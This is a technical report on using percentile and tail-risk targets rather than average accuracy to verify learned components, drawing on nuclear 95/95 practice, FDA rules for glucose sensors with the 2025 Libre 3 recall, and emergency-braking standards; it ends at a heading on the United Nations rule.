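# Percentile Targets Instead of Average Accuracy for Learned Components in Safety-Relevant Systems

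## What an average hides and what a percentile target states

A percentile target requires a component to keep error, delay or some other measure of harm within a set limit in a given share of cases, such as 99% or 99.9%. Nuclear engineers have worked with such requirements for more than thirty years. Engineers now also write them for learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images and a language model that answers questions. Researchers usually summarise the quality of such a component as an average over a test set. But a component with a good average can still have a few terrible failures, and in a car or an aircraft those few may account for nearly all of the harm.

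Two imaginary position estimators for a vehicle show how an average can hide rare, large errors. Estimator A is always off by 0.5 m, while estimator B is off by 0.3 m in 99% of cases and by 20 m in the remaining 1%. B's mean error is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.497 m, slightly lower than A's, so a team that compares averages picks B, even though a 20 m error may place the vehicle on the wrong road.

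Switching to a percentile fixes this only if the percentile is high enough. The 99th percentile of the error is the smallest value that at least 99% of errors do not exceed. It is 0.5 m for A and 0.3 m for B, so a team that compares 99th percentiles also picks B, and by a wider margin than with the mean. B's figure becomes 20 m only at a higher percentile, such as the 99.9th. B's 99th percentile is also sensitive to small changes in how often large errors occur. If they occurred in 1.1% of cases instead of 1%, it would jump from 0.3 m to 20 m, while the mean would rise only slightly, to 0.517 m.

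### Loss, percentile and tail average

The general definitions need one number per case, the loss, which measures how bad a single output is: metres of position error, or the share of a tumour that a segmentation program missed. Write ℓ for the loss on a case from the operating distribution, the mix of situations that the component meets in use, and F(t) for the probability that ℓ ≤ t. The percentile (statisticians also say quantile) at a share p is

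q(p) = the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ p.

The exceedance probability of a limit L is the probability that the loss on one case is greater than L, which equals 1 − F(L). The percentile target "q(p) is at most L" is equivalent to "the loss exceeds L with probability at most 1 − p". If q(p) ≤ L, then F(L) ≥ F(q(p)) ≥ p because F never decreases, so the exceedance probability is at most 1 − p. Conversely, if the exceedance probability is at most 1 − p, then F(L) ≥ p, so q(p) ≤ L because q(p) is the smallest t for which F(t) ≥ p.

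An engineer can check a target in metres either by estimating the error's percentile and comparing it with the limit, or by counting how often the error exceeds the limit. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes the same two methods for reactor calculations and notes that counting is more practical when a design must respect several limits at once, such as those on temperature and oxidation. A case counts as an exceedance if any quantity passes its limit, whereas estimating a percentile requires a single number by which to rank the cases.

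Neither form takes any account of how far past the limit the bad cases go. The tail average, which finance and optimisation researchers call conditional value at risk or CVaR, does:

CVaR(p) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from p to 1.

The tail average at p is the mean loss among the worst 1 − p of cases. For estimator A it is 0.5 m at every p. For B at p = 0.95, the worst 5% of cases consist of 1% with an error of 20 m and 4% with an error of 0.3 m, so the tail average is (0.01 × 20 + 0.04 × 0.3) / 0.05 = 4.24 m. This is far worse than A's, even though B has the better 95th percentile. The tail average is never smaller than the percentile at the same p, so keeping it under L also keeps the percentile under L. It is harder to estimate, though, because it depends on the size of the worst losses, and a test set contains only a few of those. No finite test set can put an upper bound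 on it unless the engineer can assume some maximum loss.

A low mean limits how often large losses occur, but only weakly. If the mean loss is m, Markov's inequality guarantees that the loss reaches L in at most a fraction m/L of cases. To guarantee from the mean alone that position error reaches 2 metres in no more than 0.1% of cases, an engineer would need a mean error of at most 2 millimetres.

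### What counts as a case

The requirement "under 2 m in 99% of cases" is incomplete until someone defines a case. Usually the model is fixed and the cases are inputs, such as images, patients or runway approaches. Many components also give different results on the same input, so the percentile can be taken over repeated runs. For example, a language model picks its words partly at random, and a driving computer may need longer for one camera frame than for an identical one, depending on what else the processor is doing. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting values also make different mistakes, so a percentile can be taken over retrained models, but it then describes the training procedure rather than the particular network a customer receives.

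Pooling these sources of variation can hide important differences. A classifier that is wrong in 1% of all runs over all inputs might fail on every run for one input in a hundred, or it might fail independently in one run out of a hundred on any input. Taking the majority answer from three runs cuts the error rate to about 0.03% in the second case but doesn't help in the first. Likewise, a training procedure that produces 99 perfect networks and one that fails on every input has the same pooled failure rate as a procedure whose networks each fail on 1% of inputs, but the difference matters to a customer who buys only one network.

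### Why engineers ask for a percentile

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of using learned components in cars, robots and medical devices to a difference between two professional cultures. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a member of the report's committee, says in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a machine could strike a person.

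The committee compared the best vision program's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap, and that designers will have to add safeguards such as radar and lidar (laser ranging) that still work when the camera software fails. The comparison is rough because ImageNet accuracy is a share of images, while safety standards often count failures per hour of operation. Converting one into the other requires assumptions about how many images matter and how their errors combine, but the gap is enormous under any plausible conversion.

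A worst-case requirement on a camera network cannot be tested, because nobody can try every image. A percentile target is the closest testable requirement. Setting p closer to 1 moves the target towards the worst case but requires more data, and the formulas later in the report give the exact amount.

One reason to set a percentile target is that harm can jump at a threshold. A car with a position error of 0.1 m is no safer than one with an error of 0.3 m if both stay in their lane, but a car that drifts out of its lane is in danger however small its earlier errors were. Mendizábal Sanz borrows an example from reliability engineering, in which a beam breaks when the load exceeds its strength. He treats the computed severity of a reactor accident as the load and the regulatory limit as the strength, so the exceedance probability becomes a probability of failure.

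The designer of a path planner that leaves 1 m of clearance has to know how often the position error will exceed 1 m, and a mean error of 0.497 m does not give that frequency. Designers usually divide the tolerable risk of a whole system among its parts and set a target for each, as the National Academies committee described. Percentile targets need care in this division because percentiles do not add. Suppose two independent copies of estimator B are chained so that their errors sum. Each has a 99th percentile of 0.3 m, but the chance that both errors are at most 0.3 m is only 0.99² = 98.01%, so the 99th percentile of the sum is 20.3 m. Exceedance probabilities are easier to combine. If each of D parts exceeds its limit with probability at most (1 − p)/D, then the chance that any of them does so is at most 1 − p, whether or not their failures are independent. Mendizábal Sanz similarly warns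 that meeting every reactor limit separately at the 95% level does not establish that the plant meets all of them together at that level.

An average can also improve when developers work only on cases that were already fine. Suppose a position estimator is wrong by 0.2 m on the 90% of roads that are easy and by 3 m on the 10% that are hard. Its mean error is 0.48 m. If the developers halve the error on easy roads only, the mean falls to 0.39 m, but the 99th percentile stays at 3 m. Learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average loss over the training data, and the National Academies committee pointed out that they tend to reach a low overall error by trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. Easy cases can distort percentile targets too, because padding the test set with empty motorways lowers the measured exceedance probability as well as the mean.

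### When the average is the right target

Where harms add up, the expected loss is the quantity to control. If a sorting robot occasionally dents a parcel, the total damage over a million parcels will be close to a million times the mean damage per parcel, and it can't be predicted from any percentile. A percentile target can even make matters worse, because a developer who only has to meet a 99th-percentile target has no reason to improve the worst 1% of cases or to keep them from getting worse. If B's rare errors were 200 m instead of 20 m, its 99th percentile would still be 0.3 m, though its mean would rise to 2.297 m.

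Safety engineers also use averages. The National Academies committee defined safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which puts rare meltdowns and frequent car crashes on one scale. In outlining the benchmarks it wanted, the committee described risk as the product of harm and probability. Summed over the possible outcomes, that product is an expected loss. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a classifier's wrong answers each have a loss of 1 and its right answers a loss of 0, the average loss over the operating distribution equals the probability of failure on demand. This probability is a reliability measure in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems.

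The same method turns any exceedance probability into an average, by setting the loss to 1 when the error is above L and to 0 otherwise. The dispute is therefore about how harm grows with error. If harm is proportional to error, the mean error is the right thing to limit. If harm starts at L and stays constant above it, the right thing to limit is the exceedance probability. If harm starts at L and keeps growing, as it does when a car hits a wall at higher speed, an expected cost or a tail average is better, perhaps with a percentile limit as well. The mean of the raw error is hard to defend for a physical system with a fixed safety margin, but it is the figure developers most often have available.

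### How many cases a target needs

Nobody knows the loss distribution of a real component. The engineer has a test set of n cases and wants to conclude from it that q(p) ≤ L, with a small chance δ of accepting a component that misses the target. In the simplest test, none of the n cases exceeds L. Suppose the component misses the target, so that a case stays within L with probability below p. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n stay within L is then below pⁿ. The engineer picks n so that pⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln p is negative, gives

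n ≥ ln δ / ln p.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 59 cases for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th. The number of cases is approximately 3/(1 − p), so each additional nine in the percentile requires about ten times as many. Demonstrating an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per case would take about three billion cases with no exceedances. Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest losses in a sample, can work with fewer cases but requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

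The 95% describes the test, not the component. If an engineer repeated the test on fresh samples, a component that missed the target would pass fewer than one time in twenty. Mendizábal Sanz writes the requirement as two nested probabilities, the inner one over cases and the outer one over samples, and contrasts it with a version that merges the two. The merged version requires only a 95% overall chance that the next case falls below the largest loss seen so far. By symmetry, that chance is n/(n + 1) after n cases, so 19 cases are enough. He prefers the nested form because it is generally stricter.

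A test that tolerates no exceedance at all is harsh on a good component. One that truly exceeds the limit in 0.5% of cases meets a 99th-percentile target comfortably, and it would still fail a 299-case test more than three times in four. Tolerating a few exceedances takes a larger sample. Put the n losses in ascending order and call the k-th smallest the k-th order statistic. This value lies below q(p) only if at least k of the n losses do. The number of losses below q(p) follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, with a probability of at most p per case. So the k-th order statistic is an upper bound on q(p) with confidence 1 − δ whenever

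Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ 1 − δ, with i running from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Setting k = n, which means taking the largest loss as the bound, gives back 1 − pⁿ ≥ 1 − δ, the formula for a clean test. The component passes if the chosen order statistic is no larger than L. The number of cases needed for 95% confidence grows as follows:

| Exceedances allowed | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
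|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The engineer has to choose the row before the test. Someone who plans 59 cases, finds one exceedance, and then runs 34 more to reach the 93 cases in the next row gives the component two chances to pass. A component that exceeds the limit in exactly 5% of cases then passes about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

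Often the record of a test holds only passes and failures. With k exceedances in n cases, the upper confidence bound on the exceedance probability is the value π that solves

Σ C(n, i) πⁱ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with i running from 0 to k.

*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, works through an example with a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 97.9%. The binomial bound at 95% confidence puts the true miss rate at no more than about 3.5%, and so the recognition rate at at least about 96.5%. If the true miss rate were above 3.5%, a result this good would have had less than about a 5% chance of occurring. The raw figure would appear to meet a requirement of 97%, but the data do not support that conclusion. The institute instead used a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior belief about the rate,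 and got a lower figure of 96%. It then reduced this to 95% to allow for uncertainty about the classifier's own probability estimates.

Each of these bounds applies to a single percentile or limit. Other methods bound the whole loss distribution at once, so an engineer can choose the percentile after seeing the data.

### The nuclear industry's 95/95 rule

The order-statistic bound dates from 1941, before any of the components discussed here existed. Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, wanted a statistical counterpart to the tolerance limits that factories use to accept or reject parts, and the statistician Samuel Wilks solved the problem. Herbert Robbins later proved that only order statistics can give limits that hold for any distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* connects this result with the method's drawback that it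 needs more data, or gives looser limits, than a method that can rely on a known distribution.

Reactor safety analysts adopted Wilks's method around 1990, as Mendizábal Sanz recounts. American rules from 1974 required plant owners to simulate a loss of cooling water with deliberately pessimistic models. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed realistic models instead, provided the results met the old limits "with a high level of probability". A guide from the same year set that level at 95% but included almost nothing on the uncertainty that comes from running a finite number of simulations. The German safety company GRS addressed that uncertainty. Its analysts drew the uncertain inputs at random, ran the full simulation code for each draw, and used Wilks's formula to reach 95% confidence. Regulators then began to ask for both 95% probability and 95% confidence, and "95/95"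 became the standard level. In the simplest version, an analyst runs the code 59 times and checks that the highest temperature of the fuel's metal cladding across all runs is below the limit.

*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. However, the largest of 59 values is an erratic and usually pessimistic estimate of a 95th percentile. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) applied the method to a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645, and got a typical bound of 2.313, about 41% too high. Part of the excess comes from rounding. Because k must be a whole number, the confidence achieved in small samples often exceeds the confidence requested,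 as *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out. Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that an analyst who repeats the whole exercise has a non-negligible chance of finding a higher limit. For two sets of 59 runs, that chance is one half, by symmetry. A higher second limit is a problem for a regulator who has just approved the first, but it does not contradict the 95% confidence, since both limits may well lie above the true percentile. Pal and Makai recommend the sign test, which counts how many outputs stay under the limit. Using more runs and a lower order statistic also helps because it reduces the variance of the estimate, as *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) notes.

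Under the American rule, analysts have to examine the whole plausible range of sizes and locations for the pipe break that starts the accident. They cannot treat the size of the break as another random input, even though it is uncertain too. The regulator therefore asked for a percentile over the inputs it was willing to regard as random, and for something closer to a worst case over the break.

### Where the independence assumption fails

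All the sample sizes above assume that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and that their distribution is the one the component will meet in use. A reactor analyst can satisfy the first assumption by picking inputs with a random number generator, though Mendizábal Sanz still warns analysts to make sure that the sampling is truly random. Random sampling does not ensure that the input distributions are realistic. Someone who tests a learned component takes cases from roads, hospitals or users, and has much less control. The National Academies committee remarked that statistical guarantees on the loss exist but rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

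The most common problem is that cases are not independent. Suppose a car records 3,000 video frames without an exceedance, which would be enough to support a claim about the 99.9th percentile if the frames were independent. If the frames come from only 30 drives, and frames from the same drive tend to succeed or fail together because they share the weather, the road and the camera, the evidence is closer to 30 cases than to 3,000. Thirty cases without an exceedance can support a claim about the 90th percentile, but not about a higher one.

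When the operating distribution changes, a component can start to miss its percentile target, and more testing on the old distribution will not reveal this. A detector might exceed its limit in 5% of night scenes and never by day. If 1% of the test cases are night scenes, the exceedance probability is 0.05%, and the detector meets a 99.9th-percentile target. If a fleet that drives at night 10% of the time uses the same detector, the probability rises to 0.5%, five times what the target allows. The National Academies committee gave a medical example in which a veterans' or rural hospital buys an imaging system that its developers trained on patients at a university hospital, and conditions that were rare in the training data turn out to be common. Adversaries cause a more severe shift because they deliberately choose inputs on which the component fails.

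Reusing the test set causes subtler harm. If developers test 20 candidate models that each just miss the target, each on its own clean test set at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Tuning a single model against one test set until it passes has a similar effect and is harder to detect.

To handle changing conditions, the National Academies committee proposed dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto a motorway, and verifying the required accuracy within each instead of relying on one overall distribution. It also proposed benchmarks that require a component to keep its risk tolerable across a range of scenario mixes. This resembles the treatment of pipe breaks in the American reactor rule, and it prevents the permitted 1% of exceedances from all falling on one kind of road. Verifying each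 scenario separately requires many more test cases. To show that a component meets a 99th-percentile target in each of 50 scenarios, with 95% confidence in each scenario taken separately, an engineer needs 299 cases per scenario, or 14,950 in total, with no exceedances. A simple way to get 95% confidence in all 50 claims together is to allow each a δ of 0.001, which raises the requirement to 688 cases per scenario and 34,400 in total.

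## Glucose sensors: accuracy bands written into US regulation

People with diabetes wear continuous glucose monitors on the arm or abdomen for 10 to 15 days at a time and use the readings to decide how much insulin to take. Since 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a rule that divides a sensor's readings into ranges and sets accuracy targets for each range, with 95% confidence. The rule resembles the National Academies committee's proposal to verify a component scenario by scenario. The FDA's published reviews give the results for each product.

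### From electric current to insulin dose

The monitor's probe sits in the fluid just under the skin. An enzyme on the probe, glucose oxidase, reacts with glucose and produces an electric current proportional to the glucose concentration. Every one to five minutes, an algorithm converts the current into a new reading in milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL).

In its simplest form, such an algorithm subtracts a background current and divides by the probe's sensitivity, the current it produces per unit of glucose. The manufacturer sets the conversion at the factory. If one probe has only 60% of the sensitivity that the algorithm assumes, a true level of 200 mg/dL comes out as 120, and the error lasts as long as the probe does. Other errors come and go. Glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood when levels change quickly, and some substances interfere with the reaction. More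 than 500 mg of vitamin C a day can falsely raise the readings of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that monitor. (A 510(k) is a shorter review in which the manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on the market.)

None of FDA's summaries for the Libre 3 or for Dexcom's G6, G7 and G7 15 Day discloses a learned algorithm. The closest is the G7 15 Day's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which mentions a "new glucose algorithm" but doesn't explain how Dexcom built it. FDA also keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, but AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that FDA finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in such summaries. The list could therefore miss a learned algorithm that the manufacturer describes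 in other words. The accuracy rule applies whether or not the software is learned, because it limits the errors in the readings.

A reading that is far too high can lead to a dangerous insulin overdose. Suppose a person aims for 120 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. If their true level is 120 but the monitor shows 220, they would take two units, enough to push their glucose towards 20 mg/dL. An error of 10 mg/dL would change the dose by only a fifth of a unit. Severe low glucose can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and, rarely, death. If a reading is far too low, the wearer may skip insulin or eat sugar when their glucose is already high.

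The FDA cleared these monitors to replace routine fingerstick blood tests, so a wearer may have no second measurement to compare. Sometimes no person reviews the reading. The iLet dosing software, for example, automatically raises or lowers insulin using readings from compatible monitors, according to Innolitics' site of FDA device records.

### The customary average

Manufacturers usually summarise accuracy as the mean absolute relative difference, or MARD. A study pairs each sensor reading with a laboratory measurement of blood drawn at about the same time, and then computes

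MARD = 100% × (1/n) × Σ |sensor reading − laboratory value| / laboratory value,

where the sum runs over all n pairs. A lower figure is better, and recent monitors score between 8% and 9%.

The Dexcom G7's overall MARD hides a large difference in accuracy between adults and children at low glucose readings. Innolitics' *Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* reproduces FDA's summary, which breaks the results down by glucose range. Weighting each range by its number of readings gives an overall MARD of about 8.2% for adults and 8.1% for children aged 7 to 17. When the sensor showed less than 54 mg/dL, a seriously low level, 79.7% of adult readings were within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value, compared with 52.5% of the children's. The children's readings in this range were too low by 17.7 mg/dL on average, but they made up 162 of 8,068 pairs, too few to have much effect on the overall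 MARD.

MARD also depends on the mix of glucose levels in the study. For the Libre 3 in adults, it was 14.2% for readings below 54 mg/dL and 6.0% for readings above 250 mg/dL, so a study with a larger share of high readings would produce a lower MARD for the same sensor. Investigators often change this mix by deliberately raising or lowering participants' glucose to collect enough readings at the extremes.

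### The bands in 21 CFR 862.1355

FDA wrote the rule when it authorised the Dexcom G6 in March 2018. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) contains the full text and added it to the Code of Federal Regulations as section 862.1355 of title 21. An "integrated" monitor can send its readings to other devices, including automated insulin pumps. A monitor that meets the rule can go through the shorter 510(k) review. Otherwise, it falls by default into the strictest device class and needs full premarket approval. FDA (2026) cleared further versions of the G7 under the rule in June 2026.

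For adults, the manufacturer must calculate the share of readings within each error band. The lower one-sided 95% confidence bound on that share must exceed the required percentage. The last column gives the Libre 3's results from 200 adults and 23,503 pairs, with the lower bound in brackets.

| Sensor reading | Error band | Lower bound must exceed | Libre 3 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±15 mg/dL | 85% | 88.1% (86.2%) |
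| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 70% | 79.8% (77.7%) |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±15% | 80% | 92.6% (91.1%) |
| Below 70 mg/dL | ±40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.2% (98.9%) |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% | 99.7% (99.6%) |
| Above 180 mg/dL | ±40% | 99% | 100.0% (99.9%) |
| Whole range | ±20% | 87% | 91.0% (89.9%) |

Each row is a percentile target. The first requires the 85th percentile of the absolute error to be at most 15 mg/dL, and the fourth requires the 98th to be at most 40 mg/dL. Together they set a tight limit on most errors and a looser one on the largest. Below 70 mg/dL, the limits are in mg/dL because a percentage band would shrink to a few mg/dL. The Libre 3 met every requirement, most narrowly in the fifth row, where its lower bound was 0.6 points above the required value.

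Four more limits apply directly to the study data, with no confidence bound:

- When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, no paired blood value may be above 180.
- When the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL, no paired blood value may be below 70.
- No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is truly falling faster than 2.
- No more than 1% may show it falling faster than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is truly rising faster than 2.

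The first two ban gross contradictions, which would reverse the treatment a person needs. A study that finds none doesn't show that they never occur. Even if the 3,667 low readings in the Libre 3 study were independent and included no contradictions, the true rate could be as high as about 0.08%. The regulation sets no minimum number of readings, so a manufacturer that runs a larger study is more likely to record a contradiction and fail. The regulation allows errors just short of a contradiction if they are rare. In the Libre 3 study, one or two of the 1,950 adult readings between 40 and 60 mg/dL coincided with a blood value between 161 and 200, an error of at least 100 mg/dL.

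The 99% requirement also does not make large errors rare in daily life. A monitor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so if 1% of them were more than 40% off, the wearer would see nearly three such readings a day on average.

The rule defines its ranges by the sensor's reading, not the true glucose level. This suits a wearer who has only the reading to go on, but it does not directly limit how often the monitor misses a real low. With its alarm set at 60 mg/dL, the Libre 3 missed 24.2% of low-glucose events in adults. Some of these misses may involve only small errors. If the true value is 58 mg/dL and the sensor reads 62, the error is well within the 15 mg/dL band, but the alarm does not sound. The rule addresses alarms by requiring manufacturers to publish their rates of missed and false alerts in the labelling.

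The percentages apply only to adults. For children, the requirement is weaker, and the manufacturer has to show "similar accuracy" or justify the lack of data. In the paediatric studies, the lower bound on the share of readings below 70 mg/dL that were within 15 mg/dL was 67.5% for the G6, 77.5% for the Libre 3 and 79.9% for the G7, all below the 85% required for adults. FDA nevertheless cleared the two Dexcom monitors from age 2 and the Libre 3 from age 4. Small samples explain part of the shortfall, especially for the G7, which had 85.7% of these readings in the band, but they do not explain the G6's result, because only 76.1% of its readings were in the band.

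### Why a thousand readings can count as a hundred

Suppose a new sensor gets 88% of its readings below 70 mg/dL within the 15 mg/dL band. For n independent readings, a common approximation to the lower 95% bound is

0.88 − 1.645 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / n).

This gives 86.3% with 1,000 readings, so the sensor passes, but only 82.7% with 100 readings, so the same sensor fails. The exact binomial bounds are a little lower, at about 86.2% and 81.3%. Under the approximation, a sensor with a true share of 88% needs about 320 independent readings to have an even chance of passing.

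Readings from one wearer, like video frames from one drive, tend to succeed or fail together, because they usually come from a single probe and share the same body and medicines. If each wearer contributes m readings, and ρ is the correlation between two readings from the same wearer in whether they fall inside the band, then n readings are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 wearers, 20 readings each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 readings are worth only about 95. The sensor that passed comfortably now fails. Taking more readings from the same 50 people hardly helps, because the figure can never rise above 50/0.5 = 100.

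The study behind the rule shows the effect. FDA's summary for the Dexcom G6, which Innolitics republishes, gives 1,920 readings below 70 mg/dL from a study of 159 adults, with 88.5% of them in the band. If the readings were independent, the lower confidence bound would be about 87.3%. The published bound is 85.4%, which is barely above the required 85% and is what one would expect from around 290 independent readings. Dexcom's statisticians evidently allowed for the dependence between readings. If they had ignored it, the G6 would have appeared to exceed the requirement by more than two percentage points.

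How a manufacturer averages over wearers also matters. FDA's summary for the G7 15 Day reports that 93.2% of 2,192 low readings were within 15 mg/dL, with a lower bound of 89.3%. The same summary gives 79.0% for the 286 readings below 54 mg/dL and 91.5% for the other 1,906, which combine to 89.9%. The higher figure may come from giving each wearer equal weight, so that a few people with many bad readings count for less. The 3.3-point difference is larger than the margin by which the G6 or the Libre 3 passed this requirement.

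### The 2025 recall

Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues argue in *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy* that monitors cleared under the rule are accurate enough to guide treatment directly. The study results support this for adults whose sensors perform like the ones in the trials, but many people received sensors in 2025 that might not match that performance.

On 24 November 2025 Abbott wrote to customers that certain Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* put the number of affected sensors in the United States at about 3 million. iHeart's *Malfunctioning Glucose Monitors Linked To 7 Deaths, Over 700 Injuries* (2025) reported that the fault came from a single production line. By 14 November Abbott had counted 736 serious injuries and seven deaths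 associated with the problem, with all of the deaths outside the United States. By 7 January 2026 reported injuries had reached 860, with no further deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. On 4 February FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. These reports do not establish that a false reading caused each injury.

The premarket studies could not have detected a fault that arose later in production. FDA cleared the Libre 3 in May 2022, three and a half years before the recall. Much of the evidence came from an earlier study of the Libre 2, which FDA accepted because the two sensors are physically identical apart from their size and data transmission. Only 56 adults wore the Libre 3 itself. A confidence bound from these studies applies only to sensors made the same way as those tested, whatever percentile is chosen.

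Even a fault already present during the trial could have gone undetected. If one sensor in 1,000 were defective, a study of 200 sensors would have only an 18% chance of including one. A study that did include one might still meet the accuracy bands. Suppose one sensor in 200 is defective and contributes its proportional share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, all of them more than 40% too low. Then 0.5% of the readings in this range fall outside the 40% band, where the rule allows almost 1%. This percentage is the same whether the errors are scattered over 200 people or all fall on one person for two weeks. The difference matters a great deal to the wearer, because FDA's notice links the danger to low readings that persist "over an extended period". An isolated false reading is easier to notice against the readings before and after it.

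A target for sensors as well as readings would address this. The manufacturer would define a defective sensor, for example as one with more than a tenth of its readings outside the 40% band, and then limit the share of defective sensors. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 sensors is defective would require testing 2,995 sensors and finding no defective ones. That is about 15 times the number of adults in the Libre 3 results, which covered 200.

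The rule instead requires manufacturers to have controls during production and at release that keep every product within the specifications. Those controls can include sampling, but it has the same limits. A clean test of 299 sensors from each batch would rule out only defect rates above 1%, at 95% confidence. Harm at a much lower rate can still affect many people. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reported that, according to Abbott, about 60 of the injuries occurred in the United States. That is roughly one for every 50,000 sensors in the US recall.

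## Emergency braking tests: passing every run or most runs

A regulator testing a car's emergency braking may see only a few runs in each condition, whereas a glucose study yields thousands of readings. An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted, or adds force when the driver brakes too gently. Under the American rule, a car fails if it touches the test target on any run. Under the United Nations rule, which applies in Europe and Japan, a car may repeat a failed run and can still pass with a limited share of failures.

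### From camera image to brakes

Most systems use a camera, often together with radar. A neural network trained on labelled images marks the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame and gives each a confidence score. Other software tracks these objects across frames and computes the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. The car brakes when the time is short enough and the confidence is high enough. Neither rule requires learned software, because both apply to tests of the finished car.

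An emergency braking system can miss a real hazard or brake for one that isn't there. Engineers can reduce missed braking by accepting a lower confidence score or by braking earlier, but with the same sensors and network, both changes cause more false braking. Waiting for more camera frames reduces false braking but increases missed braking. At 60 km/h and 30 frames per second, the vehicle travels more than half a metre during each extra frame, which leaves less distance to stop.

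The conflict gets worse with speed. A car that decelerates at 9 m/s², hard braking on a dry road, must start braking v/(2 × 9) seconds before it would otherwise collide, where v is its speed in metres per second. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 5 km/h towards the middle of the path of a car 1.8 m wide. At 42 km/h, the car must start braking 0.65 seconds ahead, when the pedestrian is 0.9 m from the middle and reaching the edge of the car's path. At 60 km/h, it must start 0.93 seconds ahead, when the pedestrian is still about 0.4 m outside the path and could still stop at the kerb. Real brakes also need time to build up pressure, so the decision has to come even earlier.

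False braking has to be much rarer per object than missed braking, because a car passes so many harmless objects. Suppose it passes 100,000 of them for every real emergency. A system that wrongly brakes for one in 10,000 is right about harmless objects 99.99% of the time, yet it brakes falsely ten times for each real emergency, and each time the driver behind may be unable to stop.

### The American rule

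In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit low-speed emergency braking to nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and about 90% of those built in 2022 had it. Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, issued the final rule in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, known as FMVSS 127. Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029. According to the rule, most deaths and injuries occur above 40 km/h, at speeds the 2016 promise did not cover. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and mitigate 24,321 injuries a year.

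Carmakers petitioned for changes, and NHTSA (2024) rejected most of them that November. The braking system must operate between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In each track test, at speeds up to 100 km/h, the car must stop or slow down enough to avoid touching the dummy vehicle or mannequin. Some pedestrian tests take place in the dark, when 77% of pedestrian deaths occur.

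The car must meet the requirement on every run NHTSA chooses to conduct, and the rule does not limit the number of runs. If the loss is the speed at impact, the limit is zero, and the share of runs allowed to exceed it is also zero. This is a worst-case requirement over the conditions the test procedures allow.

### The United Nations rule

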